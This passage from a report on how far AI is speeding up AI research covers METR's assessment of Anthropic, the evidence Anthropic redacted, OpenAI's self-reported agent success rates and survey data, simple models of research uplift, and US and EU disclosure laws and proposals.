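| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, plausibly 1.3× or 3× |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range, which has hardly any acceleration at its low end, comes mainly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

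Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would mean that 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make 1.9 the better estimate for Anthropic.

METR lists several other reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. The AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, further automation could add to them, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical impact.

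### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say which ones depended on redacted evidence.

According to Bot Mutiny, the things METR could not describe include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public version therefore contains a benchmark trend but no figure for compute-equivalent gain. METR concluded that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The missing evidence would not have settled every question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

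Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions more fully in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

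METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. These facts are a reason for some caution about the 80% figure, which depends on private evidence and personal judgement. They matter less for the finding about training compute, because METR could look at the actual figures.

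METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows why outside access is still useful. The public version of the report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than 2. One of its leading indicators implied 1.97. METR judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

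Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Her conclusion depends on the baseline, because METR compared current progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest earlier rate. If that rate was 20% higher than the average, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.6.

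### OpenAI's reports on its own research

OpenAI published two reports on research acceleration in 2026, both without an outside assessor. In September it announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had grown by then, but so had the available compute, so the record doesn't show how much Codex contributed.

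According to the November report, the success rate of agents working alone also rose on four-to-eight-hour tasks, from 13% in March to 35% in October. Success varied widely by type of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, lists rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 29% for building environments to train and test models, and 25% for writing inference software. OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The figures would understate the improvement if staff began to assign harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they learned which tasks to avoid.

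OpenAI divides its measurements into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs are lines of code, experiments and its own version of the ECI. The first two measure research activity, and only the ECI measures the resulting models.

The amount of work done by agents has increased far more than the rate of capability growth. Agent work rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an 11-fold increase. OpenAI's ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's industry trend of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, and because the two figures cover different models and periods, their ratio doesn't measure OpenAI's acceleration.

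OpenAI also asked researchers where the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from. Those in post-training and safety credited people with all of them. Some in pre-training said they had developed ideas jointly with Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. These answers are useful evidence about who invents new methods, but OpenAI did not describe the methods or say how much compute they saved.

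### From faster staff to better methods

Researchers who work faster don't necessarily find better methods at the same rate. They may run more experiments without finding anything useful, or wait for chips to become available. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to calculate how much an eightfold increase in Anthropic's code output had raised its researchers' total output. In his July 2026 note, he uses a standard economic formula:

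researcher uplift = M^β,

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. One commenter described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

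Cotra estimates how much faster researchers must work to double the overall pace of progress. Part of that progress comes from growth in training compute, which has not sped up. If compute supplied a share s of the earlier progress, then methods must now improve faster by a factor of

(A − s)/(1 − s),

where A is the overall acceleration. For a doubling, the factor is 2.5 if s is one third and 3 if s is one half, which matches the range Cotra gives. At METR's lower estimate of 1.4, it would be only 1.6 to 1.8.

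Finding methods requires both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so labour must speed up by the square of the speedup in finding methods. She widens her estimate of the speedup in finding methods to a factor of 2 to 3, which implies a factor of 4 to 9 for labour. She then raises her labour estimate to about 10, because easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster.

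Her result is close to the estimate Anthropic's staff gave in informal Slack polls, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and because individual productivity is different from the company's rate of progress.

Under the same assumptions, the estimated speedup depends heavily on the survey answer. With s at one half, and leaving aside the loss of easy improvements, a true uplift of 12 would make overall progress 2.2 times as fast. An uplift of 5 would make it 1.6 times as fast, and an uplift of 2 would make it 1.2 times as fast.

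In its survey, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep access to leading coding agents, which may be an easier question to answer. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its compute. If a team's output is proportional to its size, someone who is indifferent between losing the agents and losing 40% of the team values the agents as a 1/0.6, or roughly 1.7-fold, increase in labour. The companies and questions differ, but the gap between 1.7 and 12 is a good reason not to use either number in a model of algorithmic progress without other evidence.

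People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes METR's experiment with 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. They took 19% longer on tasks randomly chosen to allow AI, yet afterwards they believed AI had made them 20% faster. AI agents have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the error in self-assessment is still a reason to be cautious about self-reported speedups.

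In May 2026 METR criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative.

### What the law makes companies disclose

Neither of the main American state laws on frontier AI requires a company to publish its training methods or the compute they save. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that covers its intended uses and summarises their risk assessments. They must send summaries of the risks from using their models internally to the state, and these could reveal something about automated research. The law lets developers redact trade secrets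 from published documents if they explain the redactions as far as they can.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. A discovery that halves the cost of training would not itself count as an incident under either law.

Algorithmic progress can also weaken California's rules. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic has said that most Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If that figure includes all the training the law counts, the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to them, however capable they are.

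The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation of their training methods, main design choices and training compute, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The Act protects this information as confidential, so a regulator can use it to help estimate algorithmic progress, but the public can't.

### Proposals for further disclosure

OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to report their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop more capable successors. METR's *A proposal for better informing the public*, from October 2026, sets out questions about research acceleration that METR thinks the public needs answered. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a third party should survey staff in the same way at every company. It favours surveying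 employees who understand the different meanings of "uplift" over a representative sample. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic's information.

These proposals would show whether research is speeding up, but measuring algorithmic progress requires efficiency figures. The most useful figure would be a yearly compute-equivalent gain, with the reference method and amount of compute stated. Tom Davidson has asked companies for two versions of this figure, one with growing compute and one with constant compute. An outside assessor could check the calculation against internal records and publish only the results.

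McCandlish's objection is strongest for information about methods and bottlenecks. A company that learned which part of a rival's training had improved most would know where to spend its own research budget. A single yearly figure reveals much less, but rivals can still use it. If a company has gained 2-fold in a year and learns that a competitor gained 6-fold, it knows it is probably missing something valuable, just as other developers learned from the release of o1 that reasoning training was worth the cost.

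It has also become harder to argue that every internal measurement must stay private for commercial reasons. OpenAI published its pre-training losses in November, and Anthropic soon published its own, along with an upper limit on the compute used for most of its recent models. Both companies evidently decided that some figures they had kept private were safe to release.

Publishing the figure a year late would reduce the remaining risk. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, ordinary progress would by then have improved on the methods behind the figure by a factor of 2.8. But the public would also learn of a sudden acceleration a year late, too late to respond, so a regulator or outside assessor would need to see the current figure confidentially.
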